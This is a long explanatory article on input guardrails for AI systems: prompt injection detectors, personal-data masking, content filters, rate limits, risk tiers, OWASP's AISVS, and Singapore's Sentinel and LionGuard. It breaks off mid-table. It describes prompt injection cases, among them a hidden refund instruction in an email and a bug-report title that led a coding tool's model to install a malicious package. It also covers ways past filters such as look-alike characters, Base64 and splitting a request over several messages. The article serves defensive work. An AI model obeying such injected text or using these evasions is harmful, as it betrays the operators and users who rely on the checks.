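# Input guardrails for AI systems by risk tier: prompt injection, personal data, content policy and rate limits

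## What input guardrails do, and why risk changes them

An input guardrail is an automatic check on text, files or requests before an AI model acts on them. Organisations use these checks with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. The checks limit how much one user can ask for, keep personal data away from the model, catch text written to hijack it, and block subjects that the operator does not want it to handle. They stop some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. How an operator should balance these two errors depends on how much harm a failure could do. A company can give its own staff a drafting aid with hardly any checks, but using the same settings for an agent with access to customers' bank accounts would be reckless.

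GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, reserves the word "guardrail" for components separate from the model. Models have safety training, but a separate component lets the operator test, tighten or replace a check without changing the model. The software company Red Hat distinguishes input guardrails from output guardrails, which check the model's answer before the user gets it, and from runtime guardrails, which restrict what the model can do with tools.

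### One request, four checks

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support chatbot where a parcel is and pastes in an email from a courier. The message travels from the browser to the shop's application, then usually through a gateway, a server that passes traffic to the model. Four checks can run along the way.

The rate limit comes first. It counts requests from one account or network address over a set period and blocks any beyond a fixed number, regardless of what they contain.

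The personal data scan comes next and searches the message for information that identifies a person. Email addresses and card numbers have a known format, so a simple pattern search finds them, but names have no such format. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, makes the same distinction and adds that prompt injections are also hard to catch with fixed patterns because attackers write them to get past security.

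Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. Red Hat explains that it works because a language model processes the developer's instructions and the user's data as one stream of text, with nothing in its architecture to separate them. An injection is direct when a customer types it into a chatbot, and indirect when it arrives in other content the chatbot reads, such as a courier's email with a hidden line telling it to issue a refund. The customer may not know about an indirect injection. The injection detector is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely an input is to belong to a category, and the guardrail acts when the score passes a threshold.

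The content policy filter checks the message against the operator's written rules for which subjects and requests the system accepts. These rules can exclude dangerous requests, such as those for weapons instructions, or irrelevant ones. Databricks' *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints*, the manual for one commercial gateway, includes a sample rule that would stop a customer support assistant from answering a request for a lasagna recipe. Many products also use this filter, or the injection detector, to check for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its rules forbid.

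No common standard fixes this order, but it saves time and computation because a request that fails an early check never reaches the more demanding ones. Bhavsar, in *Implementing AI Guardrails*, advises running the fastest checks first and keeping the whole system within 50 to 200 milliseconds. A rate limit needs only a counter. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* describes a gateway that runs keyword and personal data checks itself, but calls a separate model for semantic screening and an outside moderation service for some other checks. The option that takes the most computation is a second language model that judges each message, which FINOS warns has a "non-trivial computational cost" because it adds an evaluation to every query.

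Scanning for personal data early also protects privacy. If an outside company runs the injection detector, masking the customer's address beforehand keeps it from that company too. Databricks' gateway instead runs all the blocking checks at the same time and masks personal data only after they pass, so the checks receive the unmasked text. Running them in parallel limits the delay to that of the slowest check. But these checks use language models, and Databricks allows each one up to 30 seconds, far beyond Bhavsar's window.

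A check also covers only what the operator's product passes to it. The Databricks checks receive only the text of the latest user message, not earlier turns, attachments or tool results. They would cover the courier's email if the customer pasted it in, but not if it arrived as an attachment. Model Armor, the screening service described in Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, can scan PDFs and office documents. But it does not decode Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, and it checks each prompt separately. An attacker who spreads a request over several innocent-looking messages can therefore get past either product's checks.

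### What happens to a flagged input

Operators can choose among five actions:

- **Log**: record the detection and let the request continue.
- **Warn**: tell the user about the problem and leave the choice to them.
- **Mask**: replace personal data with a placeholder before the text reaches the model.
- **Block**: refuse the request.
- **Fall back**: send the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with some requests to its Claude Fable 5 model.

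The action a guardrail takes can depend on the score. In an example from GovTech, an application logs content scoring up to 0.33, warns the user between 0.34 and 0.66, and blocks anything higher. The action can also depend on the type of problem. Masking suits personal data, because a customer who writes "email me at" followed by an address still gets an answer if the model receives a placeholder instead of the address. Masking makes little sense for a jailbreak, where the whole request is the problem.

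Vendors recommend logging what a guardrail would catch before letting it block anything. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect mode" that does this, so that an operator can count false positives before they affect customers. Google Cloud gives the same advice for its "inspect only" setting. The trial period matters partly because the settings are easy to misread. A threshold of "high" in Google's service flags only content that is almost certainly a violation, whereas a filter strength of "high" in Amazon's blocks content even when the system has low confidence that it is a violation. An operator who switched services and kept the setting at "high" would therefore change from lenient to strict filtering, or the reverse.

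### Failing open and failing closed

Guardrails sometimes time out or crash. They can then fail open, which keeps the service running by letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, which stops requests so that no unchecked text reaches the model.

The large platforms differ in how they handle a request when a guardrail fails. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states, in its guidance on model output, that a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The only trace is an error message in the response data, which the developer has to look for. Databricks fails closed, meaning that its gateway blocks the request if a check fails, times out or returns an answer that the gateway cannot parse. However, a guardrail in logging mode lets the request through silently. LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* documents a guardrail that plugs into an open-source gateway.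 This guardrail fails closed by default, but one line of configuration reverses that.

US federal practice already ties this choice to risk. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) System and Communications Protection (SC) Standard* (2025) requires boundary protection devices to "fail secure" only for high-impact systems. The standard was written for firewalls and similar equipment, not language models, but its reasoning carries over well. An hour without filtering will probably do no damage when a company's own staff are drafting text, but it might when an agent that can send money is reading web pages.

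### Four risk tiers

Risk tiers group AI systems by how much harm a failure could do. Four tiers are enough for most decisions about input guardrails.

| Tier | What a failure could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Waste time or cause minor embarrassment | An internal drafting aid without sensitive data |
| Moderate | Expose personal data, or mislead or offend the public | A public chatbot, or any system that handles personal data |
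| High | Move money, open private accounts to an attacker, or wrongly cost someone a job or a loan | An agent that acts on private accounts, or a system used in a regulated decision |
| Highest | Contribute to deaths on a large scale | A model able to help someone make a biological weapon |

The lower three tiers resemble the impact levels that US federal agencies have used for two decades. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004) calls the impact of a security breach low if the harm would be "limited", moderate if it would be "serious", and high if it would be "severe or catastrophic", which includes loss of life and major financial loss. Agencies rate the impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. In one of the standard's examples, sensor readings in a power plant need no confidentiality, but tampering with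 them would have a high impact.

The standard also has a "high water mark" rule, under which a system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. This rule is useful for AI systems because they tend to gain connections over time. A drafting aid in the low tier moves to the moderate tier once somebody links it to the personnel files, even if most people still use it only to polish emails. A January draft from NIST (2026) on security controls for predictive AI assumes that the systems are moderate impact.

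The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, spam filters carry minimal risk and chatbots limited risk, while recruitment, lending and disease diagnosis are high-risk uses. The Act bans uses whose risk it considers unacceptable, such as social scoring. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Risk levels* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

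The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to the European Commission, the earlier date covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, while the later date covers products such as lifts and toys. The law firm Cooley reports that the law postponing the duties, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

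The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can serve many different applications, separately from its four levels. According to the Council of the EU, those that pose systemic risks must comply with stricter rules. The highest tier comes more directly from AI developers' own safety frameworks, in which companies commit to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to give real help with a biological weapon. Other schemes use different tiers; for example, the security standard from OWASP, a software security non-profit, has three levels.

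### When blocking pays

A short calculation connects the tiers to the settings of a guardrail. Let *p* be the probability that a particular input is an attack, *F* the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss. Blocking costs something only if the input is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Letting the input through costs something only if it is an attack, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which rearranges to

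*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false positive (*F* = 1, *M* = 9), the operator should block anything with more than a 10% chance of being an attack. If it does 999 times as much, the threshold falls to 0.1%. The components of *F* are fairly concrete. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) lists interrupted work, reduced trust in the safeguard and extra operating costs. *M* is much harder to estimate, especially in the highest tier, where the event has not happened and the operator can only argue about orders of magnitude.

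The rule also casts doubt on default thresholds. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates detectors whose default threshold is 0.5. By the formula, that threshold is right only if a miss and a false positive are equally harmful and the score is a true probability. GovTech points out that most machine learning models are poorly calibrated by default, so the share of inputs scored at 50% that are actually harmful may be far from half. In tests reported in *From Detection to Decision* (2026), a detector called Jev missed 64.9% of attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Two versions of Prompt Guard, a family of small open classifiers from Meta, each missed more than 90% at their default settings.

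### Rare attacks and false alarms

When attacks are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. The detector catches 95 attacks but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 flags are real attacks.

That percentage is the *p* to use in the blocking rule. With *M* = 9, it is far below the required 10%, and blocking every flagged request would cause 9,999 units of harm to avoid 855. With *M* = 999, blocking the same requests is justified. Blocking breaks even when a miss does about 105 times as much harm as a false positive.

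The example's assumptions are, if anything, optimistic about the detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated how the precision of two trained detectors, the share of their flags that are real attacks, changes as attacks become rarer. The better detector's precision fell from 0.893 with one attack in ten inputs to 0.070 with one in a thousand. *From Detection to Decision* fixed the false positive rate at 1%, found detection rates between 0.9% and 12.5%, and concluded that none of the methods could support automatic blocking at a low false positive rate. Its figures come from a mixture of test sets assembled for the study, not from natural traffic, so they don't predict how the methods would perform on an ordinary chatbot. Still, at a 12.5% detection rate, the imaginary service would catch only 12 or 13 attacks among the same 9,999 false alarms.

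A second-stage check changes the sums. Suppose the service sends every flagged request to another check with the same error rates, and suppose the two checks err independently. About 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests get flagged twice, so that a double flag is right 47% of the time. Among the requests that the second check clears, roughly one in 2,100 is an attack, or 0.048%. The blocking rule then gives different answers for different costs:

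| Cost of a miss (*F* = 1) | Block above | Flagged once, no second check (0.94%) | Flagged twice (47%) | Flagged, then cleared (0.048%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Let through | Let through | Let through |
| 9 | 10% | Let through | Block | Let through |
| 999 | 0.1% | Block | Block | Let through |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | Block | Block | Block |

The top row fits a low-tier drafting aid, where a missed attack may do no more harm than interrupting an employee. Blocking is not worthwhile there even when two checks flag an input, so a second check would waste money. Logging is sensible because it costs little and the records show the false positive rate on the operator's own traffic, which the operator will need if the system later moves up a tier.

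With *M* = 999, the second check is worth adding in the high tier because it spares about 9,900 harmless requests while letting through only about five more attacks. It examines only about 1% of the traffic, so the operator can use a slow language model or even a person. Real checks will do worse than these figures because their errors are not independent. For example, both are likely to flag a computer security newsletter that quotes a prompt injection. If the operator blocks when either check raises a flag, instead of only when both do, the detection rate rises to 99.75%, but the false positive rate nearly doubles.

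Agents (models that take actions with tools, such as browsing or sending email) increase the number of checks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* notes that a system that screens every tool output sees far more harmless outputs than injected ones. If an agent reads 20 pages or files per task, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 18% of its tasks will have at least one. One remedy is to check less often. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar calculations for impersonation fraud, recommends concentrating checks on high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share of cases and a false alarm is easier to accept. For example, a callback before a large transfer annoys fewer people than a block on routine calls.

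The bottom row of the table applies to the highest tier. When a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a false positive, the second check can no longer clear any requests, and all 9,999 harmless users in the example are refused. The operator can instead make false positives less harmful. Where *M* is very large, the blocking threshold falls almost in proportion to *F*. If getting an answer from a weaker model is a tenth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal, the operator can switch to that model at about a tenth of the probability needed to justify a refusal, provided the weaker model cannot give the dangerous help.

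## OWASP's security standard: input checks at three levels

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) is a list of security requirements for systems that use AI. OWASP, the software security non-profit, wrote it so that developers, security engineers and auditors could test a system against one requirement at a time. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on topics from training data to monitoring. It is modeled on OWASP's older standard for web applications.

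AISVS provides technical controls to use alongside frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but no method of its own for assessing risk. An operator therefore has to work out how much harm a failure could do before choosing one of the standard's three levels.

### Who each level is for

| Level | Controls | Systems it is meant for | Closest risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential baseline | All AI applications, including internal tools and low-risk systems | Low |
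| 2 | Standard controls for sensitive data or consequential decisions | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data | Moderate |
| 3 | Advanced controls against sophisticated attacks | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, high-value targets, regulated industries | High |

The first three columns follow OWASP's descriptions, and the last roughly matches the levels to the four risk tiers. Every system should meet Level 1, so a team aiming for Level 2 must meet the requirements of both levels. Most production systems should meet at least Level 2.

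Level 1 covers the mistakes and simple attacks that any AI application can face. Level 2 adds protection for systems that hold something worth stealing or make decisions that affect people. Level 3 is meant to counter attackers with the skill and patience to get past standard defences.

The descriptions overlap, though. A drafting aid that thousands of employees use every day is both an internal tool (Level 1) and a production system (Level 2). Software that screens loan applications makes consequential decisions (Level 2) in a regulated industry (Level 3). Choosing the higher level is a sensible way to settle such cases, and it follows the "high water mark" rule that NIST applies to federal systems.

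None of the three descriptions mentions a model that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Level 3 was not designed for that danger, but it is still useful to the developer of such a model because they have to expect sophisticated attackers.

Contracts that cite AISVS should give the version as well as the requirement number, because the numbering changed when version 1.0 reduced the 14 chapters of a spring 2026 draft to 12. OWASP recommends identifiers such as "v1.0-C9.4.3" for this reason.

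### Where the input checks are

Chapter 2 of AISVS covers input validation. A March 2026 draft shows what the chapter may contain, although the final wording and levels may differ. Besides injection detectors and content classifiers, the draft's inventory of controls, available in Japanese translation as *付録 D* ("Appendix D"), includes limits on input length, the removal of invisible characters, and the conversion of look-alike letters to a standard form. Without that conversion, an attacker can hide a forbidden word from a keyword filter by replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", which looks the same to a person but is a different character.

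The draft also lists an "instruction hierarchy", in which the system's instructions take priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. This rule covers how the model should treat text that has already reached it, so it can still help when a detector misses an injection.

Input checks also appear in version 1.0's chapters on agents and their tools. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, an overview by Beard from the security consultancy LRQA, describes requirements for systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to outside tools. The operator must screen tool output for indirect prompt injection before the model reads it. The operator must also limit the model to approved MCP servers and check that data arrives in the expected format. An approved list costs less to run than a classifier and never wrongly blocks data from an approved server, but it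 doesn't protect against text that an attacker plants on one of those servers, for example in an email or a customer review.

The chapter on agents requires a form of rate limit called "execution budgets", which cap how much an agent can do in one run. It also requires loop controls and circuit breakers that stop a runaway process. Limiting user requests would not be enough, because a single request can set off hundreds of actions. An injected instruction that traps an agent in a loop could run up a large bill without the user sending a second message.

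Chapter 12 covers monitoring, logging and anomaly detection. OWASP gives more detailed advice on this subject in a separate guide to AI security, the AI Exchange. Its section *2. Input threats* recommends logging the date, time, user, inputs and outputs for each use of a model, and looking for suspicious patterns. These include a high frequency of requests and a suspicious series of inputs, which can reveal an attack spread over several messages.

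If an operator masks personal data before it reaches the model but logs the original message, an attacker can still steal the data from the log. The operator should therefore mask the data before logging it too, unless investigators need the original text. In that case, the log needs the same protection as the customer database.

### A support chatbot at Level 2

The online shop's support chatbot belongs at Level 2 because customers use it and it processes their personal data. The shop should meet the Level 1 and Level 2 requirements in every chapter that applies to its system, and it can leave out those at Level 3. An auditor would go through the requirements one by one, but the purpose of the levels already gives a reasonable plan for the four input checks:

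- **Rate limit:** The chatbot needs one because anybody on the internet can send it requests. The shop should also log use by account or network address, so that staff can investigate unusual patterns.
- **Personal data:** This is one of the reasons the chatbot is at Level 2, so the shop needs a way to find and mask card numbers and other details that the model does not need.
- **Prompt injection:** The detector should check what the customer types and whatever else the chatbot reads, including attachments and replies from the order system.
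- **Content policy:** A filter for dangerous or abusive requests is worth having on a public service. A rule against lasagna recipes is optional from a security point of view, since an off-topic answer wastes money but exposes nothing.

The shop can reasonably skip measures meant to stop a determined expert attacker, such as hiring specialists to test its particular filters with attacks they keep revising. It can also skip the MCP requirements if the chatbot has no tools and answers only from a fixed set of help pages.

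That changes once the chatbot can look up orders through an MCP server, because the shop has to screen the server's replies. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, it enters the high risk tier because it moves money. OWASP's descriptions don't clearly move it to Level 3, since a small shop is neither a high-value target nor critical infrastructure. But the agent chapter includes human approval for high-impact actions, and the shop could require it for refunds above a certain amount.

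### No required detection rate

Critics of the draft complained that it told teams to screen inputs for prompt injection without saying how many attacks the screen had to catch. A team could then pass with a detector that misses most of them. The complaint is awkward for the project because its co-leader, Rico Komenda, in the conference talk *OWASP AISVS* (2026), describes the standard as building on the idea that security should be "verifiable and measurable".

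OWASP explains its numbering with a similar requirement from version 1.0: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can confirm that a schedule exists and that the operator keeps to it, but the operator decides whether the credentials should change every day or every year.

OWASP has good reason not to put a single detection rate in its standard, because the rate depends heavily on the attacks in the test and on how many false positives the operator will accept. Every detector in *From Detection to Decision* would have failed a requirement of 95% detection at a 1% false positive rate, yet a vendor could probably meet it by choosing an easier test. OWASP could still require operators to state a target and show evidence that they meet it, and a recent statistical method makes that evidence easier to produce.

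### Certifying a missed-attack rate

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guardrail made of a general-purpose language model and a written prompt. The prompt explains the policy, and the model answers "block" or "allow". The operator chooses a maximum missed-attack rate, α, and the method looks for a prompt that keeps the rate below α while letting through as many harmless requests as possible.

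Adjusting a threshold would be simpler, but it requires a score, which many hosted models don't provide. Anthropic's Claude interface has no setting for returning the probabilities behind an answer, and OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them. With these models, the wording of the prompt is the main thing an operator can adjust.

The simpler of the paper's two procedures, called CPS, has four steps:

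1. An automatic prompt optimiser writes a fixed number of candidate prompts, *N*, using only training data.
2. The guardrail runs each candidate on a separate set of labelled attacks and counts the misses. A standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson bound, turns that count into an upper limit on the true missed-attack rate.
3. CPS keeps the candidates whose upper limit is no higher than α.
4. From these, it picks the prompt that lets through the most harmless examples. If no candidate qualifies, it returns nothing.

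The upper limit is necessary because a prompt can do well on a small test by luck. If the guardrail catches all *m* attacks in the test, the limit is

1 − β^(1/*m*),

where β is the accepted probability that the limit is too low. Testing many candidates gives luck more chances, so CPS divides the total accepted error by *N*. With a total of 5%, a single prompt gets β = 0.05, but each of 20 candidates gets only 0.0025. The formula then gives the smallest test that could certify a prompt, assuming it misses nothing:

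| Maximum missed-attack rate (α) | Attacks needed, one prompt | Attacks needed, 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 |

A prompt that misses some attacks needs a larger test. With 300 attacks and a target miss rate of 5%, a single prompt could miss up to eight and still qualify. If it were one of 20 candidates, it could miss only five, or 1.7%. A small business could collect enough examples for a 5% target, but a 0.1% target requires thousands of realistic attacks, which few operators have.

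CPS cannot help if all its candidate prompts are poor. The second procedure, CRISP, keeps generating new ones. In each round, it has a language model rewrite the best certified prompt to block fewer harmless requests and the most promising uncertified prompt to catch more attacks. The model receives a few difficult examples from the training data, along with the prompt's current missed-attack rate and the target. Ten rounds produce at most 21 prompts, including the original.

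This creates a statistical problem. If CRISP received its results on the certification data after every round, it might end up with prompts that suit those particular examples and do worse on new ones. A procedure called Guess-and-Check restricts the information CRISP receives. It first calculates the upper limit from the training data and rejects the prompt if that limit is above α, without using the certification data. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation on the certification data. If the limit from the training data is the higher of the two, CRISP receives only confirmation that the check succeeded and uses that limit. If not, CRISP receives a rounded result, and the failure uses up part of a fixed budget. The search ends when the budget runs out.

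Jawad and colleagues tested the procedures on four datasets covering prompt injection, leaks of the system prompt and disclosure of sensitive information. On held-out test data, the selected prompts consistently kept to the target missed-attack rate, and they let through more harmless requests when the target was looser. CRISP helped most where CPS could not find a good prompt that qualified.

The certificate limits missed attacks but not false positives, so a prompt that blocks everything would pass. The method does limit how much worse the chosen prompt can be for harmless users than the best certified candidate, but this limit can be loose. With 20 candidates, 1,000 harmless test examples and a further 5% chance of error, the formula allows a gap of 11.6 percentage points. If all the candidates are too strict, the chosen prompt will be too.

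A fixed target for the missed-attack rate can also do more harm than good when attacks are rare. In the earlier service, with 100 attacks among a million requests, lowering the missed-attack rate by one percentage point stops one more attack, while raising the false positive rate by one point blocks 9,999 more harmless requests. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, lowering the missed-attack rate by one point is worthwhile only if it raises the false positive rate by less than about 0.1 points. An operator should therefore compare several values of α on its own traffic before promising one to an auditor.

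Jawad and colleagues' weakest assumption is that the test examples are independent samples from the same distribution as the attacks the guardrail will face. This is reasonable for old jailbreaks copied from the internet, but it fails for adaptive attacks, in which somebody keeps revising the text until the guardrail lets it through. A certificate is therefore good evidence for a public chatbot at Level 2 but much weaker evidence at Level 3, where the extra controls are meant to stop sophisticated attackers.

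### Using someone else's model

Many organisations use a model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a provider's computers. They cannot inspect the model's training data or change its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Critics therefore argue that these organisations cannot apply much of AISVS. The chapter on training data, for example, is of little direct use to a company that pays for access to Claude or GPT.

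OWASP says buyers can use the requirements when they assess vendors and outside models. A bank can ask its provider for evidence on a particular requirement and choose another provider if the evidence is poor. A small business has far less influence and will usually have to rely on whatever the provider publishes.

This problem affects input checks less than most of the standard. The shop's own software handles each message before sending it to the provider, so the shop can count requests, mask card numbers and run a detector no matter who owns the model. The shop also decides which tools to connect and what to log. It has less control if the guardrail runs on a hosted model. CRISP certifies a prompt together with one model, so the shop should repeat the test if the provider replaces that model.

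### Why permissions matter to input checks

OWASP also publishes a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. In the 2026 edition, "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third and "improper output handling" fell from fifth to tenth, according to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026). Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, access or freedom to act than its task requires. Improper output handling means passing a model's answers to other software without checking them.

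This was the first edition to draw on recorded incidents. The 6,639 incidents counted for a quarter of the ranking, and practitioner consensus counted for the rest. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026), said that expert judgment and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency. He advised organizations to "contain what a fooled agent can reach". Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject, and incident records are also biased, since an injection that fools a model with no tools may do too little harm for anyone to report it. But that bias also reflects how much the damage depends on what the model can do.

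In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could compromise official releases of Cline, an AI coding tool, by opening a bug report with a specially written title. The model that sorted the reports could treat the title as an instruction and install a malicious package, which opened a route to the credentials for publishing new versions. An injection detector might have caught the title. A model that could only read and label reports could not have installed the package, whatever the title said.

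Steve Wilson, who co-led work on the list and is chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam, recommends restrictions of this kind. According to Constantin, Wilson advises using read-only tools instead of general connectors and limiting each request to the user's own permissions. He also recommends a separate policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

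These restrictions can let an input guardrail be less strict. Suppose tighter permissions make a miss only nine times as bad as a false positive, instead of 999 times. By the blocking rule, the operator of the million-request service could then stop blocking requests that raise only one flag, and so avoid blocking thousands of harmless users. The benefit is smaller for an agent that reads private email, because even read-only access lets an attacker learn secrets if the agent can send them out.

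## Singapore's government guardrail service: content rules by application

GovTech offers guardrails to the rest of Singapore's government through a shared service called Sentinel. An application sends Sentinel text and the names of the filters to run, and gets back a score from each one. The application then handles the scores itself, so a drafting tool for officials and a public enquiry bot can use the same filters under different rules.

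GovTech lists LionGuard for offensive and harmful content, PromptGuard for prompt injections and jailbreaks, an off-topic filter, and Cloak for personal data. A sample in GovTech's *Quick Start* (2024) shows why an application might need more than one guardrail. The text "repeat water non-stop" scored 0 in every LionGuard category and 0.29 for off-topic content, but 0.98 for jailbreaks on PromptGuard.

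In December 2024, Sentinel was still in a closed trial, and GovTech considered it unsuitable for live systems. By November 2025, GovTech was telling agencies to apply it before going live, in *What is Responsible AI?* (2025). The commercial models on the government's PlatformAI now come with Sentinel built in, according to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*.

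### How IM8 ties controls to risk

Singapore's IM8 policy sets IT security rules for the public sector. GovTech has revised it so that the controls a system needs depend on its risk level. Under GovTech's *Security Programme Management*, teams rate the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. A score of 1–4 is low, 5–9 medium, 10–14 medium high, 15–19 high and 20–25 critical.

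If a public bot will probably give a few rude answers (likelihood 4, impact 2), the risk scores 8, which is medium. A very unlikely event with the worst possible impact (likelihood 1, impact 5) scores 5, also medium. Rating both the same may be reasonable for a parking permit service, but it would badly understate the danger of a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

IM8 controls have three levels, numbered in the opposite direction to OWASP's. According to GovTech's *System Security Plan (SSP)*, Level 0 controls are mandatory, agencies apply Level 1 controls based on the risk, and Level 2 controls are best practice. A control's level can vary by type of system. For example, checking that inputs have the expected format is only Level 2 in GovTech's *Sandbox* plan for pilot systems.

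GovTech's *Generative AI* plan makes safety guardrails a Level 1 control. Each team identifies what could go wrong, sets a safety standard that reflects the potential harm, and tests the application against it. The plan recommends blocking prompt injections in both user prompts and outside content, and lists guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and GovTech as options. Like OWASP's standard, it sets no detection rate. But a team that wants to depart from a Level 1 control must submit the change to a central body, the AI Development Group.

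That group must also review any application that is public-facing, is agentic or affects the national interest before it is deployed. For other applications, the agency only has to declare the use. An internal drafting tool can therefore go live with much less outside scrutiny than a public chatbot, even if both use Sentinel.

Under the plan, an outside guardrail also counts as an external AI service because it receives the same text as the model. For confidential data, an agency can use only services that run their models in Singapore, and the provider must make a binding promise not to keep the data for more than 24 hours.

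### LionGuard 2

LionGuard 2 scores text for six kinds of harmful content, four of which have two severity levels. The table summarises the definitions in *lionguard2.py*, the model's published code.

| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Derogatory generalisations about a protected group | Calls for violence against the group, or praise of it |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for under-16s, including some factual discussion of sex | Explicit content |
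| Self-harm | Suicidal thoughts or intent, or encouraging self-harm | Self-harm that is happening or imminent |
| Other misconduct | Unethical but not necessarily illegal acts | Clearly illegal acts or credible threats of severe harm |
| Insults | One level only | – |
| Physical violence | One level only | – |

The classifier first uses an OpenAI embedding model to convert the text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network then uses those numbers to calculate a probability for each category and level, and another for whether the text is unsafe overall. GovTech can retrain this network in under two minutes on an ordinary processor. For agencies that cannot send text to OpenAI, GovTech's *LionGuard* page offers a "lite" version whose embedding model runs on the agency's own computers.

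Most of the training data came from Singaporean internet forums, where people write in Singlish, a form of English mixed with Chinese, Malay and local slang. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a final set of 26,207 texts: 20,333 local comments, 2,098 comments that a language model had rewritten as chatbot requests, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. Three language models labelled every text, and the team discarded any that received conflicting labels. This kept the labels consistent but probably also removed many of the borderline cases that a threshold has to separate.

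On a Singlish test called RabakBench, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.1, where F1 combines the detection rate with precision on a scale from 0 to 100. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails came next with 69.6, followed by Azure AI Content Safety with 66.0 and OpenAI's moderation service with 64.0. LionGuard 2 had no such lead on general English. For example, it scored 73.7 on BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers, compared with Amazon's 76.4.

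The Singlish result somewhat exaggerates LionGuard's advantage. Members of the LionGuard team created RabakBench and used LionGuard's six categories, whereas the other products' categories had to be matched to them afterwards. Tan and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for every system, although operators would normally adjust it.

LionGuard is also better at detecting unsafe text than at identifying the category it belongs to. On RabakBench, its F1 was only 58.9 for level 1 self-harm and 40.0 for violence. In about 10% of the Singlish examples, the overall score marked the text as unsafe while every category score stayed below its threshold. An application that uses only the overall score will therefore block some messages without identifying which of its rules they broke.

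### Training an off-topic filter without users

GovTech's off-topic filter is meant to catch requests outside an application's purpose, such as asking a healthcare bot to write Python code. A content classifier does not stop such a request because it contains nothing offensive. The off-topic filter compares the user's message with the system prompt, the developer's instructions that describe what the application is for, so the same filter can serve many applications without separate training for each.

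The difficulty was that a new application has no users yet, and so no real examples of off-topic messages. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, generated them instead:

1. They defined an off-topic message as one that is irrelevant to the system prompt, and listed difficult cases such as very short or multilingual messages.
2. They had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off-topic. Random seed words made the pairs more varied.
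3. They trained small classifiers on part of this data to predict whether each message suited its system prompt.

On 17,201 new synthetic pairs, the best classifier caught 99% of off-topic messages, and 99% of its flags were correct. It took about 0.03 seconds per pair on a modest graphics processor. A simple comparison of the two texts' embeddings caught 42% of off-topic messages.

Half the test messages were off-topic, far more than most services would see. If only one message in 100 were off-topic, the same error rates would make about half of the flags wrong. The messages were also synthetic, and real users may write quite differently from GPT-4o. *Fence* (2026) trains small filters for each application and tries to reduce that difference. It starts from a few real examples and repeatedly revises the instructions for generating new ones, while a second component tries to tell real and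 synthetic texts apart.

Chua and colleagues also tested whether the off-topic filter could catch harmful requests. They paired each request with a random system prompt, and one of their classifiers caught 99% of the requests from HarmBench, a public test set. But a request for bomb-making instructions is off-topic for almost any government service. The test does not show that the filter would catch a harmful request that is on topic, such as asking a grants bot how to fake an application.

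### One message, three applications

LionGuard scores each category separately, so an application can set a different threshold for each. A sexual health service, for example, could ignore level 1 sexual content, which includes matter-of-fact discussion of sex, while still blocking explicit material. GovTech advises prioritizing a high detection rate in healthcare and avoiding false positives in customer service.

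Suppose three applications receive the message "I keep thinking about hurting myself and I don't know who to tell," and LionGuard scores it 0.80 for level 1 self-harm and 0.15 for level 2. The scores and thresholds in this example are invented to show how the applications' settings could differ.

| Application | Level 1 threshold | What the application does |
|---|---|---|
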